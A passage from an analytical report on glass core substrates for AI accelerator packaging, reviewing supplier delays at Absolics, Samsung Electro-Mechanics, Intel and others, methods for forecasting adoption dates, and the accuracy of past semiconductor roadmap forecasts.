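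These tests are the last of three rounds. 陳 reports in *為量產驗證鋪路！韓媒：SKC旗下Absolics在台灣啟動玻璃基板封裝樣品評估、年內拼PoC* that Absolics first tested the bare substrates in Georgia and then their electrical behaviour in Japan. The third round, in Taiwan, tests them inside a real package under heat and mechanical stress. If the substrates pass, Absolics will begin a proof-of-concept project with customers, so passing will not in itself bring an order.

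The process seems to have caused most of the delay. The flagship design puts capacitors inside the glass and performs some functions of a silicon interposer, so Absolics is trying to solve several new problems at once. SKC now says it will add and replace equipment to raise the yield, which suggests that it built the plant before it knew exactly what the process would need. In its July report, TrendForce instead attributes the delay to changing customer requirements. Both explanations may be true, since a new requirement can require an unfinished process to be tested again.

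A shortage of money probably didn't cause the latest delay. SKC raised about 1.16 trillion won from shareholders in 2026 and set aside 590 billion won of it, roughly $420 million, for Absolics. But SKC has lost money for years and sold several other businesses to fund its move into glass and other new materials, so another long delay could make funding a problem.

Absolics has also started a simpler product without parts inside the glass. A glass sheet replaces the resin core, which makes qualification easier. SKC is discussing a proof-of-concept project for this version with a customer in mobile communications. The simpler product could become the first glass core substrate on the market, but that would not bring glass any closer to use in accelerators.

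Even a fully working Absolics plant would supply only part of the market. Its capacity is 12,000 square metres of glass a year, enough for two to three million packages the size of Nvidia's older H100, or about 1.1 million larger packages, 100 mm square, cut from 510 by 515 mm panels. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* cites an estimate that Nvidia alone will supply 12.4 million data-centre GPUs in 2028. At the larger size, Absolics could put glass in about 9% of them with perfect yield, and under 5% if half its substrates failed.

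### Promises and outcomes at the other companies

Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which makes substrates and capacitors, is at least a year behind its original schedule for glass substrates. Wccftech's *Samsung Aims To Begin “Glass Substrate” Chip Mass Production By 2026* reported the earlier target of 2026. In July 2026 the company formalized a joint venture with a Korean subsidiary of Sumitomo Chemical to make glass cores from the second half of 2027, and in August it still gave 2027 as its production date, according to DIGITIMES's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics deepens AI supply-chain bet with new contracts*.

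The venture's toolmakers had reason to doubt that date. According to the Korean trade paper The Elec, cited in TrendForce's August report, the venture had postponed its equipment orders at least three times. Its prototype had reportedly failed a reliability test by a maker of communications chips. Because the process is behind schedule, construction of the line may not begin until the second half of 2027, which would put mass production in 2028 or later.

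Intel's delay is harder to explain. In 2023 it promised a launch between 2026 and 2030, according to DIGITIMES, so a launch in 2030 would still be on time. The company booted Windows on a chip with a glass core in early 2025, but rumours then spread that it was leaving the field. In August that year, Samsung Electro-Mechanics hired Kang Duan, who had led glass substrate work at Intel, Asia Business Daily reported. Intel has since started licensing its patents, so it may be leaving part of the manufacturing to others.

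Intel has also continued its own development, and in January 2026 it showed the 78 by 77 mm sample, which had two EMIB bridges in a glass core and no microcracks in testing. TrendForce's *Glass Substrates Are Breaking Through the AI Chip Packaging Bottleneck* (2026) calls this a decisive step towards commercial use. That seems too strong a claim for a single sample, because volume production depends on how many substrates come out without cracks. Three months later, TrendForce's *Korea Challenges Intel on Glass Substrate Standards as Absolics, Samsung Accelerate Commercialization* (2026) relayed a report that the target on Intel's roadmap was 2030.

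The same article reported that the Chinese display maker BOE planned mass production as early as 2026. In October BOE told investors that its 24-layer samples, more than 100 mm on a side, had passed several reliability tests. DIGITIMES's *BOE's 24-layer glass substrates reach AI chip packaging trials* (2026) reports that customers were still validating the samples and that mass production had not started. BOE will therefore almost certainly miss the 2026 date.

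LG Innotek and Dai Nippon Printing (DNP) have set later dates and have so far kept to them. LG Innotek's chief executive says development is largely finished, apart from "a few homework problems". DNP opened a pilot line in December 2025 and planned to send samples from early 2026.

| Company | Promised date for production | Position in late 2026 | Cause of the slip, as far as known | Main sources |
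|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolics | First half of 2024, then end of 2025, then end of 2026 | Test results due in first half of 2027, no production date | Process, with changing customer requirements | Tom's Hardware; 김 |
| Intel | Second half of the decade | About 2030 | Unexplained, possibly a change of strategy | Intel; TrendForce |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | 2026, then 2027 | Possibly 2028 or later | Process: a reported failed test, which delayed the plant | Wccftech; TrendForce |
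| LG Innotek | 2027–2028 | 2028 | No clear slip | Tom's Hardware; The Korea Herald |
| DNP | Fiscal 2028 | Unchanged | No known slip | Tom's Hardware |
| BOE | As early as 2026 | Samples with customers | Customer validation unfinished | TrendForce; DIGITIMES |

No company in the table has a publicly confirmed customer for glass, although press reports name AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Nvidia. Earlier reports that AMD would use glass in processors in 2025 or 2026 proved wrong. The lack of a customer looks more like a result of the delays than their cause, because several large companies have been willing to test samples.

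### Nvidia's reported deadline

A commitment from Nvidia would change the outlook more than any supplier's promise. *玻璃基板量產，設備及特化助攻 輝達Feynman平台發表聲聲催* (林, October 2026) cites unnamed foreign media as saying that Nvidia is evaluating glass substrates for its next generation of packages and has asked suppliers to finish developing them within two years, for introduction before 2028 at the earliest. The article connects this to Feynman, the Nvidia platform due in 2028, and treats adoption as settled. But Nvidia has not confirmed the request, and it could still reject glass after evaluating it.

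The schedule would be very tight. Customers tend to choose a package 12 to 18 months before volume shipments, so Nvidia would have to decide between mid-2027 and late 2027 for a product shipping in late 2028. Absolics expects its test results only shortly before then, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics might only be starting to build its line. AUO, a Taiwanese display maker working with the glassmaker Corning, is also sending out samples and aims for volume production around 2028.

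In October Nvidia also announced deals with Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics as part of a plan to raise its dedicated substrate capacity 2.5-fold over three years. If much of the added capacity is for resin substrates, Nvidia can launch its next products without glass.

TSMC, which packages most of Nvidia's accelerators, is preparing for glass substrates but has not committed to a date. Zafar (2026) reports in *TSMC Bets on Glass for CoWoS as Silicon-Mimicking Thermals Beat Organic Substrates* that the company is working with Innolux and Ibiden on glass substrates for later versions of its CoWoS packaging. TechNews reported in June that TSMC had published test results for glass substrate packages.

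### What the forecasters expect

Forecasts for glass look further apart than they are, because they refer to different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| SEMI and GNC | First limited production, in selected products | Around 2028 |
| Amkor, a packaging company | Commercial use | By April 2029 |
| TrendForce | Intel's commercial use | Around 2030 |
| TrendForce | Commercial-scale production of glass cores at TSMC | After 2030 |

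All four could be right, because a small supplier could ship the first substrates in 2028 while the largest packaging company waits until the 2030s.

The SEMI forecast is the easiest to misread. SEMI (2026) projects growth of 67.2% a year from 2028 to 2040, based on the average of three scenarios. Over 12 years, that multiplies the market by

1.672¹² ≈ 480.

Sales in 2028 would therefore be about 0.2% of those in 2040, and would take about four and a half years to grow tenfold. At that starting level, far fewer than a tenth of new accelerators may use glass core substrates. Clark Tseng of SEMI told The Korea Herald that meaningful volume was unlikely before around 2028. SEMI published its date in May, before the reports of Samsung's failed test and Absolics's latest delay.

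Yoo Dong-soo, a team leader at Amkor, said in April 2026 that he expected commercial use of glass substrates within three years. Wccftech's *Intel-Backed “Glass Substrates” Tech Will Be Ready For Commercialization Within Three Years* (2026) quotes him as saying that doubts about whether glass could survive packaging were easing. Amkor has to do that packaging, so it knows the problem well, but it is also Intel's partner on glass and stands to benefit if the technology succeeds.

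The research firm IDTechEx forecasts that the semiconductor market for glass, which includes more than core substrates, will grow from $1 billion in 2025 to as much as $4.4 billion in 2036. No glass core substrate was on sale in 2025, so the $1 billion must consist of other uses, such as carriers.

2028 looks early even for a first accelerator with a glass core substrate. Absolics still has to pass its package tests, complete a customer project and raise its yield again for mass production. Tools take seven to nine months to arrive, so if Absolics receives its results in mid-2027 and then orders more tools, they would arrive in early 2028. Installing and qualifying them could take most of that year.

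## Methods for forecasting the date

The estimate that 2028 is early for glass came from adding up the time needed for the remaining steps. A forecaster could also ask the companies, read the industry's roadmaps, poll experts or look at how long similar changes took. These methods use different information and go wrong for different reasons, so comparing the results of several is worthwhile.

Whichever method forecasters use, a range of dates with probabilities is more useful than a single date. Farmer and Lafond (2015) warn in *How predictable is technological progress?* that single-point forecasts can be dangerous if the uncertainty is large and people take them too seriously.

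### Company guidance and the slip factor

Companies know their own plans best, but their dates tend to be early. A forecaster can correct for this with a slip factor, which is the realised lead time divided by the announced lead time:

F = (actual date − announcement date) / (promised date − announcement date).

A company that delivers on time has a slip factor of 1. Intel announced in November 2003 that its high-k/metal gates would enter production in 2007, and it launched them in November 2007, so its factor was about 1. Nvidia presented Blackwell in March 2024 and planned to ship it by June, but mass production of the corrected chip began in late October. It took seven months instead of the planned three, so the factor was a little over 2.

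The forecaster corrects a newly promised date by multiplying its lead time by a typical slip factor. UDN's *宸鴻：先進封裝TGV擬2028年量產 TPCA先亮相* (2026) reports that TPK, a Taiwanese maker of touch panels, announced in October 2026 that it would start producing drilled glass for substrates in 2028. If the promised date is taken as the middle of 2028, the lead time is 20 months. A slip factor of 1.5 extends it to 30 months, so the expected date is April 2029.

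*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives two reasons why planners' forecasts are too favourable. Some planners are sincerely too optimistic, and others deliberately skew their figures to win approval or money. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason applies. DIGITIMES reported that Samsung Electro-Mechanics repeated its 2027 date for glass on an earnings call where it also presented new contracts and higher spending. A company presenting such plans to investors has good reason to give the earliest date it can defend.

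The slip factor can be misleading when the promised lead time is short. Blackwell's factor of 2 came from a four-month delay. The same delay would have given Intel's four-year project a factor of only 1.1. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) points out that dividing by the planned duration assumes that delays grow in proportion to it. If they don't, mixing short and long projects gives the wrong distribution.

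Measuring from a revised promise, such as SKC's for its Absolics plant, leaves out the earlier delay, so a forecaster should measure from the first promise. Once a company misses its promised date, a forecaster can also calculate a minimum slip factor before the product arrives. If a company promised in January 2024 to start production in January 2026 and had not done so by December 2026, its slip factor is already at least 35/24, or about 1.5.

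### Roadmaps, supply-chain reports and surveys

An industry roadmap combines the judgement of many engineers from competing companies. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* describes how the American chip industry wrote its roadmaps in 1992 and 1994, before the effort became the ITRS. Working groups for lithography, packaging and other fields each drafted a table of what the industry would need over the next 15 years. The groups circulated and compared their drafts and debated them at a workshop, which almost 300 people attended in 1994.

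The organisers of the 1994 roadmap assumed that chip complexity would keep quadrupling every three years. Many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on how to model a slowdown. The roadmap's dates therefore showed when the industry would need each technology in order to maintain that rate, which may be years before anyone can supply it.

The dates in a roadmap also depend on one another. Allan explains that if the ITRS moved one of its main requirements forward by a year, the rows that depended on it moved with it by default. Dozens of matching dates may therefore rest on a single assumption. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024), the successor to the ITRS, still looks 15 years ahead to high-volume manufacturing.

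Supply-chain reports are better for forecasting the next two or three years, because suppliers see orders before the public sees products. If a maker has reportedly ordered production tools, a forecaster can estimate when production will start by adding the usual 17 to 19 months to the order date. The weakness of these reports is that most suppliers benefit from optimism. In July 2026, *E&R Engineering advances glass substrate pilot production to 2H27* (Chen, 2026) relayed the toolmaker E&R's view that customers were adopting glass faster than expected and that tools were becoming scarce. According to a report the next month, Samsung Electro-Mechanics's glass venture kept postponing its tool orders. Both reports may be accurate, since E&R has other customers, but a forecaster who had read only one of them would have been misled.

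Expert surveys collect opinions from more people and are easier to compare over time. The eBeam Initiative, an industry group, has run one every year since 2012. Many of its questions are about extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method that now prints the finest features of accelerators. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*, 79% of the experts in the 2017 survey expected chipmakers to use EUV for at least one production step by the end of 2021. In the 2016 survey, 60% expected this by the end of 2020.

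The surveys show no gain in optimism when the date is held fixed, since 62% of the experts expected EUV by 2020 when asked in 2015 and 60% did in 2016. The article reports growing optimism, but it compares answers to two different questions, the later of which allowed an extra year. Experts whose views had not changed could have given both answers.

Multi-beam mask writers are machines that make the patterns used in lithography. Semiconductor Engineering reports that, over one year, the average date when surveyed experts expected these machines to be used in volume production became 10 months later, so it was only two months closer than it had been a year earlier. Over the same year, more of the experts became confident that the technology would eventually arrive. A survey should therefore ask separately whether a technology will arrive and when.

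An average date also leaves out people who answer "never". In an earlier survey by the eBeam Initiative, 35% of respondents thought that chipmakers would never use EUV for systems-on-chip, up from 22% the year before. It is better to report the share of all respondents who expect the technology by each year, counting those who answer "never" in the total.

Survey forecasts also depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. One reader commented under the 2017 results that the participants were "the EUV choir", implying that they already supported the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in surveys about human-level AI, different framings of the same definition shifted the answers by 10 to 15 years. Farmer and Lafond note that experts tend to share information and follow one another, so 40 similar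 answers may provide much less evidence than 40 independent ones.

### Reference classes, including cases that have not arrived

A forecaster can estimate the date from what happened to similar technologies instead of studying the new one in detail. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces this method to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and divides it into three steps: choosing a class of past cases, working out the distribution of their outcomes, and comparing the new case with that distribution. If the forecaster's own guess is two years and the class median is four, the forecaster should move the guess towards four and widen the range around it.

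Data from other industries can help if there are too few cases. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) found that 20% of the projects in its data overran their schedules by more than 100%, which is a slip factor above 2. A planner who used these projects as a reference class and wanted to be 80% sure of a date would have to double the schedule. The comparison is loose, though, because a nuclear project is usually one large structure, while a packaging line makes thousands of parts that engineers can learn from.

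The best class for a new packaging material is other materials and packages for accelerators. The difficulty is how to include those that have gone on sale but have not reached an accelerator, which the four-year median from past cases leaves out. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. They call such cases censored, and handle them with the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still waiting after time t:

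S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

There is one factor for each time up to t when an event happened, where d is the number of events at that time and n is the number of cases still waiting just before it. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that each case contributes for as long as the researchers know that its event has not happened. According to *Censoring in Clinical Trials*, a censored case counts towards n until its observation ends.

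HBM, CoWoS and FinFETs took 3, 4 and 5 years, respectively, to go from commercial availability to use in an accelerator. Two unfinished cases can be added if availability is defined a little more loosely. Powertech set up its experimental panel line in 2016, so its panels have gone ten years without reaching an accelerator. Coherent was sending out samples of 300 mm silicon carbide by August 2026, so its wafers have gone about four months.

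| Years since availability | Still waiting just before | Reached an accelerator | Factor | Share still waiting | Share if the unfinished cases are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | HBM | 3/4 | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 3 | CoWoS | 2/3 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | FinFET | 1/2 | 25% | 0% |

Silicon carbide drops out before the first event, so it has no effect on the result, which is reasonable because four months of waiting provides almost no information. Powertech's panels have a large effect because there are so few cases. With them included, the curve shows 25% of technologies still waiting from year five until the data end at year ten, and that 25% depends entirely on Powertech.

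The method is valid only if the censored cases are as likely to arrive later as the others still waiting. Clark and colleagues illustrate how this condition can fail with patients who leave a trial because the drug is making them ill. A technology that its developers have abandoned, such as the 450 mm wafer, poses the same problem. Treating it as censored on the day the project ends assumes that it still has a normal chance of arriving, so a forecaster should instead keep it in the waiting group permanently.

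### A stage model for glass

A stage model divides the remaining work into steps and estimates how long each will take. Steps that have to follow one another contribute the sum of their durations. Steps that run side by side contribute only the longest. For glass core substrates, starting in December 2026, reasonable assumptions are:

- Qualification takes 9 months, until September 2027, which leaves Absolics a few months for a customer project after its test results.
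- Expanding the line takes 18 months, the middle of the usual range from tool order to production.
- The ramp takes 12 months, the slow end of the ITRS range.

The model estimates when one supplier's expanded line will reach full output. Accelerators with glass could begin shipping some months earlier, during the ramp. Reaching the 10% threshold could take longer, because one line may be too small to supply a tenth of the market.

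If each step waits for the one before, the total is

9 + 18 + 12 = 39 months, or March 2030.

If the supplier starts expanding the line straight away, during qualification, the total is

max(9, 18) + 12 = 30 months, or June 2029.

The customer's design work takes 12 to 18 months, so it fits within the 18-month expansion if the customer chooses glass by the time the expansion begins. If the supplier expands early but the customer waits for qualification before choosing glass, the design work could delay the first shipments.

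SKC seems closer to the first plan. 陳 reports that it assigned 37.6 billion won in 2026 to customer approval and running costs, about 6% of the money it had raised for Absolics, and put off any large expansion until it had seen the test results and demand. TPK has chosen the second plan. It aims to finish validating its core technology at the end of 2027 and start production in 2028, which leaves at most a year for work that normally takes 17 to 19 months. To meet that date, it will have to order tools before validation ends. It plans to spend NT$6 billion on a plant and production lines over two years.

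Both totals apply only if the substrates pass. *Probabilistic Branching*, part of a scheduling guide by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommends treating a failed test as a separate branch with its own probability. The branch includes finding the cause, planning and making the repair, and retesting. Suppose glass has a 40% chance of failing and a failure adds 12 months. That delay is longer than the four to seven months estimated for a failed round on an established package, because glass makers may have to change their process.

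| | One step at a time | Expansion begun during qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Glass passes (60%) | 39 months, March 2030 | 30 months, June 2029 |
| Glass fails once (40%) | 51 months, March 2031 | 33 months, September 2029 |
| Weighted average | 43.8 months, July 2030 | 31.2 months, July 2029 |

A failure delays production by 12 months under the first plan but by only three under the second, because the supplier is still building the line during the other nine. However, if the repair requires different tools, the supplier under the second plan will have bought the wrong ones and will lose some of the time it saved.

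### Turning the stages into probabilities

The durations are guesses, so the forecaster next replaces each one with a range. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* describes the usual method. The forecaster gives a shortest, most likely and longest duration for each step, and assumes that the probability rises linearly from the shortest to the most likely, then falls linearly to the longest.

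| Step | Shortest | Most likely | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| Line expansion | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Ramp | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The longest values are further from the middle than the shortest ones because work can overrun by much more than it can finish early.

A computer then draws a random duration for each step, gives glass a 40% chance of failing, and calculates the finishing date. One run might draw 11, 22 and 14 months and a failure, which adds 12 months. If the steps happen one at a time, the total is 11 + 12 + 22 + 14 = 59 months, or November 2031. With early expansion, it is max(11 + 12, 22) + 14 = 37 months, or January 2030. After thousands of runs, the share that finish by a given date is the estimated probability of finishing by then.

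| Full output by the end of | One step at a time | Expansion begun during qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0% | under 1% |
| 2029 | 3% | 57% |
| 2030 | 49% | over 99% |
| 2031 | 91% | 100% |
| 2032 | over 99% | 100% |

Subtracting each row from the next gives the probability of finishing in each year. For the first plan, 2030 is the most likely year at just over 45%, followed by 2031 at 42%. The chance of finishing within the original 39 months is about 8%, even though that total uses the most likely duration for every step. In GAO's example of building a house, the planned completion date had a similar likelihood, about 7%.

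The simulation understates the uncertainty. If a second and a third test could each fail with the same 40% probability, the chance of finishing by the end of 2031 would drop from 91% to 79%, although the figure for 2030 would barely change. The simulation also treats the steps as independent, but the cracks that delay qualification could also slow the ramp, so long delays are more likely than the table shows.

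Parallel steps carry a risk that GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* calls merge bias. If two independent steps each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is only 36%. With three steps it is 22%. A glass accelerator needs an approved substrate, a working line and a finished chip design all at once, so it can easily be late even when each is likely to be on time. If the same cause can delay all three, they also tend to be on time together, and the chance is higher than 22%.

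A model built from separate risks can show what causes a delay, which ranges cannot. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a hospital project in Las Vegas for which GAO interviewed 14 experts and built a model from 20 risks. A similar model for glass would include cracking, copper filling, tool deliveries and changes in customers' requirements, each with a probability and a delay in months.

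The combined forecast gives the first plan three times the weight of the second because SKC is waiting for results. The resulting probability is 17% by the end of 2029 and 61% by the end of 2030. The model assumes that suppliers don't give up. Allowing a one in five chance that they do lowers these figures to about 14% and 49%, and makes the probability about 75% by the end of 2031.

### Why growth curves cannot date the start

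Once a technology is on the market, its share of new products often follows an S-shaped logistic curve,

s(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the final share, t₀ the date when it reaches half of L, and k the speed. The exponential term equals 9 when the share is 10% of L and 1/9 when it is 90%. To fall by a factor of 81 it needs

ln(81) / k ≈ 4.39 / k years.

A material's rise from 10% to 90% of its final share takes 2.9 years if the logistic growth rate k is 1.5 per year, and 8.8 years if k is 0.5. SEMI's projected growth of 67.2% a year for glass corresponds to a k of about 0.51 in the early, nearly exponential part of the curve. If glass kept to that curve, the same rise would take about eight and a half years.

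Forecasters can fit a logistic curve only after some sales. The material's share is zero until the first accelerator ships, and a logistic curve is never exactly zero, so the data so far fit a fast rise in 2028 and a slow one in 2035 equally well. SEMI assumed a 2028 start in its scenarios and calculated the growth from there, so a two-year delay in the start would delay everything after it by two years.

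Wright's law has a similar limit. It relates the cost of a product to x, the total number made so far:

C = C₁ × x^(−b).

Each doubling of x lowers the cost by the same percentage, which is 20% if b is 0.32. If early glass substrates cost three times as much as resin ones, five doublings would multiply their cost by 0.8⁵, or about a third, making the two about equal. A maker that had produced 10,000 substrates would by then have produced 320,000, and would have had to sell nearly all of them at a higher price than resin. The start date therefore depends on whether there are buyers at that price, which the formula assumes.

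*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested Wright's law on 51 products and technologies, assuming that the forecaster already knew future production. For many products, Wright's law predicted costs no better than assuming that they fall by a constant percentage each year, because production grew at a fairly steady rate.

Farmer and Lafond also show how quickly such forecasts lose accuracy. In their simplest model, the typical error τ years ahead is proportional to √(τ + τ²/m), where m is the number of past yearly changes in the data. With five yearly changes, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead. Glass core substrates do not yet have even one year of commercial sales to provide such data. Some technologies never get cheaper. Farmer and Lafond note that solar modules have fallen in price by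 about 10% a year since 1980, while the cost of nuclear electricity has roughly doubled or tripled over its history.

### Signs to watch, in order of weight

A forecaster should revise the date as evidence comes in. A sign should get more weight if it is expensive to produce and unlikely to come from a project that is going badly. The table lists the signs from strongest to weakest.

| Sign | Why it matters | Glass core substrates in December 2026 |
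|---|---|---|
| Firm orders for production tools | The maker loses money if it is wrong, and delivery times set the earliest start | Samsung Electro-Mechanics's venture reportedly postponed its orders |
| A customer that confirms a product | Customers choose a package 12 to 18 months before volume shipments | None confirmed |
| Published reliability data | Outsiders can check the number of parts, the conditions and the failures | Absolics expects results in the first half of 2027 |
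| Money for a plant | It is a large commitment, but a finished plant can wait years for an approved product | Several makers have committed funds |
| Samples sent to customers | They are cheap and may come from an unfinished process | Several makers |
| A new or repeated date | It costs the company almost nothing | Nearly every maker |

Tool orders are a better guide to the production date than funding. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, for example, signed a joint venture worth 482.1 billion won (about $310 million) in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but the venture can't produce anything until its tools arrive.

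Bayes' rule shows how far a sign should move a forecast. The forecaster turns the probability into odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the sign appears when the event is going to happen than when it isn't. Take the 49% chance that a glass line reaches full output by the end of 2030, and suppose that a maker announces a firm order for volume tools by mid-2027. If such an order would appear in 60% of the cases where the line is ready in time and 15% of the others, the ratio is 4 and

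odds = (0.49 / 0.51) × 4 ≈ 3.8, or a probability of 79%.

If mid-2027 passes without an order, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.85, or 0.47, and the probability falls to 31%. The 60% and 15% are judgements, but writing them down in advance makes it harder to explain away a missing order.

Signs often arrive together, and multiplying by a ratio for each would count the same evidence twice. For example, a supplier may order tools because a customer has signed. The order would also show that the supplier was expanding before qualification had finished. A forecaster could account for this by giving the second plan more weight in the stage model, but should then not also apply the ratio of 4.

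### Wording a question that can be scored

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes only if people agree afterwards on what happened. *Industry luminaries are confident in high-NA EUV and curvilinear photomasks* reports that 80% of respondents in 2023 expected "broad adoption" of high-NA EUV, the newest lithography machines, by more than one company by 2028. Three years later, The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* reported that Intel had processed over a million wafers with these machines. Samsung and SK hynix planned to use them in production from 2028, and TSMC from 2030. If they keep to those plans, more than one company will be using high-NA in 2028, but people could still disagree about whether adoption without TSMC is broad and whether "by 2028" includes the year itself.

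A question about glass should settle such points before anyone answers it:

"By 31 December 2030, will a company have shipped at least 10,000 units of a single model of data-centre AI accelerator whose package substrate has a glass core? Glass in an interposer or a temporary carrier does not count. The answer will be based on either a statement by the accelerator's maker or a published teardown together with a shipment estimate from a research firm named in advance. If neither exists by 30 June 2031, the answer is no."

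A second question can use the threshold of 10% of a year's new accelerators. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, because these connect a forecast to a decision. A substrate buyer might ask for the probability of the same event if Absolics passes its package tests by 30 June 2027, and ignore the answers if Absolics doesn't pass by then.

The Brier score measures the error as (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if glass ships in time and 0.64 if it doesn't. A good score on one question could be luck, so it helps to ask the same question for the end of each year from 2028 to 2032. A forecaster who is always a year too early will score badly on the years around the true date, even if they score well on the distant ones.

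## How accurate past forecasts were

Today's forecasts for glass can't be checked until about 2028, but the chip industry has published dated predictions since the early 1990s, and most of those dates have passed. Chipmakers reached some milestones years ahead of schedule and others about a decade late. The milestones they reached early were mostly changes that factories could make with existing tools, while the late ones needed new machines or new materials.

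### Changes that came early

The American chip industry's 1994 roadmap gave a year for each generation of chips, named by the size of its smallest features. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* reproduces those years and lists when Intel launched processors of each generation. Intel matched the roadmap in 1995 and 1998 and was early after that. It reached 130 nm in 2001, when the roadmap had forecast 2004, and 65 nm in 2006, when the roadmap had forecast 70 nm for 2010. Counting from 1994, Intel reached every generation after 250 nm in 70 to 77% of the time the roadmap allowed.

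High-k/metal gates also arrived early. According to *Engineers Achieve Breakthroughs Enabling Implementation of High-k Dielectrics at 45 nm Technology*, an April 2005 announcement by the research consortium Sematech, the ITRS then placed the 45 nm generation in 2010, and Sematech wanted the new gates ready for it. Intel had set its own date of 2007 and met it, so a forecast based on the roadmap would have been three years too late.

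Some of this lead may come from how processes were named. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Executive Summary* (2011) criticizes press releases that claimed an "acceleration" without defining the measurement. The ITRS had used 45 nm to mean half the spacing between wires in a memory chip, while Intel used "45 nm" as the name of a process whose wires were further apart.

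Forecasts of sizes are easier to score than forecasts of names. Kyu tabulates the DRAM cell areas forecast in successive editions of the roadmap. The 2003 edition gave 0.0025 square micrometres for 2017, and the 2017 edition gave 0.00265, so the 14-year forecast was 6% too low. The 2013 edition's forecast, made four years ahead, was 40% too low. Between the 2003 and 2013 editions, a breakthrough in the cell's transistor had led the working groups to speed up the schedule too much. The 2003 forecast was accurate partly by luck, because it accounted for neither the breakthrough nor the slowdown afterwards.

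The ITRS roadmap forecast FinFETs for 2015. Intel was four years ahead of that date, but Samsung and TSMC both brought FinFETs to market in 2015. For accelerators, which depend on TSMC, the roadmap's date was a better guide than Intel's announcement.

In 2011 the ITRS also expected flash memory, the kind used for storage, to move to stacked layers of cells in 2016. The first such product came out in 2013, according to the ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures* (2013). The manufacturer had started with larger cells and more layers than the roadmap assumed.

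### EUV lithography

EUV machines print a chip's pattern with light of 13.5 nm wavelength instead of 193 nm, so they can print finer features. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors. SemiWiki puts the loss at about 30% per mirror. After eight mirrors,

0.7⁸ ≈ 6%

of the light is left. The best light source at the time gave 80 watts, which would deliver less than 5 watts to the wafer. With so little light, a machine prints too few wafers an hour to be worth its price.

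*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) covers the development of EUV from 1981 to the first products in 2019. EUV appeared as an option in the 1994 roadmap, and by the mid-1990s the roadmap's working groups thought the industry would need a new kind of lithography by 2005. An American consortium led by Intel aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. In the late 1990s, Intel planned to use EUV starting around 2005 or 2006 (Nanowerk, 2014).

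SemiWiki lists later forecast dates from a keynote by Wally Rhines, then head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics. In 2003 the industry expected EUV in 2009. By 2005 the expected date was 2011, and by 2006 it was 2013, a delay of four years in the space of three. In 2011 the ITRS put EUV for processors in 2015. In 2012 the president of TSMC Europe said she expected to have fixed the problems within two years, according to New Electronics' *ASML claims EUV sales technology progress*. High-volume production began in 2019, at the 7 nm generation, according to Yen's *EUV lithography*.

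Only the last forecasts of when EUV lithography would reach production were close. *Why EUV Is So Difficult*, published in Semiconductor Engineering when the machines were nearly ready, reported that Intel and Samsung both planned to introduce EUV in 2018 or 2019. Samsung did so, but Intel did not sell processors made with EUV until late 2023.

Gargini's forecast is hard to score because it was vague. He recalled in Semiconductor Digest that he had expected "something decent" around 2010. ASML shipped its first pre-production machine that year, so the forecast was exactly right if such a machine counts as "decent", but nine years early under a stricter reading.

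Orders for EUV machines were misleading, although firm tool orders are normally one of the best signs that production is near. New Electronics reports that ASML had a backlog of ten EUV machines, worth about €1 billion, for volume manufacturing sites. That was around 2013, six years before volume production. The orders showed that customers were serious, but the machines still couldn't print wafers fast enough.

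### III–V channels

The 2011 edition of the ITRS kept the earlier production date of 2019 for III–V transistor channels but said 2015 was possible. The 2013 device chapter listed requirements for these transistors in a separate table, with indium gallium arsenide for one type and germanium for the other, and forecast production in 2018. Semiconductor Today (2015) reported that Intel planned to move away from silicon transistors at 7 nm, around 2018, and that many people expected indium gallium arsenide to replace silicon.

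As of December 2026, no mainstream processor uses III–V channels. The 2013 chapter had already listed reasons to doubt its own date. III–V crystals have different atomic spacing from silicon, so films of them grown on silicon wafers tend to have flaws. A chip that combined them with ordinary silicon circuits would probably need three different gate insulators, and every manufacturing step would have to tolerate the same temperatures. The roadmap's successor, IRDS, placed more emphasis on germanium and silicon-germanium in *More Moore* (2016), which listed variability, tunnelling leakage and the cost of new factory equipment as problems for III–V.

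Gargini's rule would also have cast doubt on the 2018 date. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition Executive Summary* (2013) describes III–V materials and germanium as a subject of current research. Under the rule, industrial development takes about five years after research ends, so 2018 was possible only if the research ended in 2013. Chipmakers made a smaller change instead. TSMC's 5 nm process uses silicon-germanium in the channel of one type of transistor and keeps silicon for the rest.

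### "Not before" and "never"

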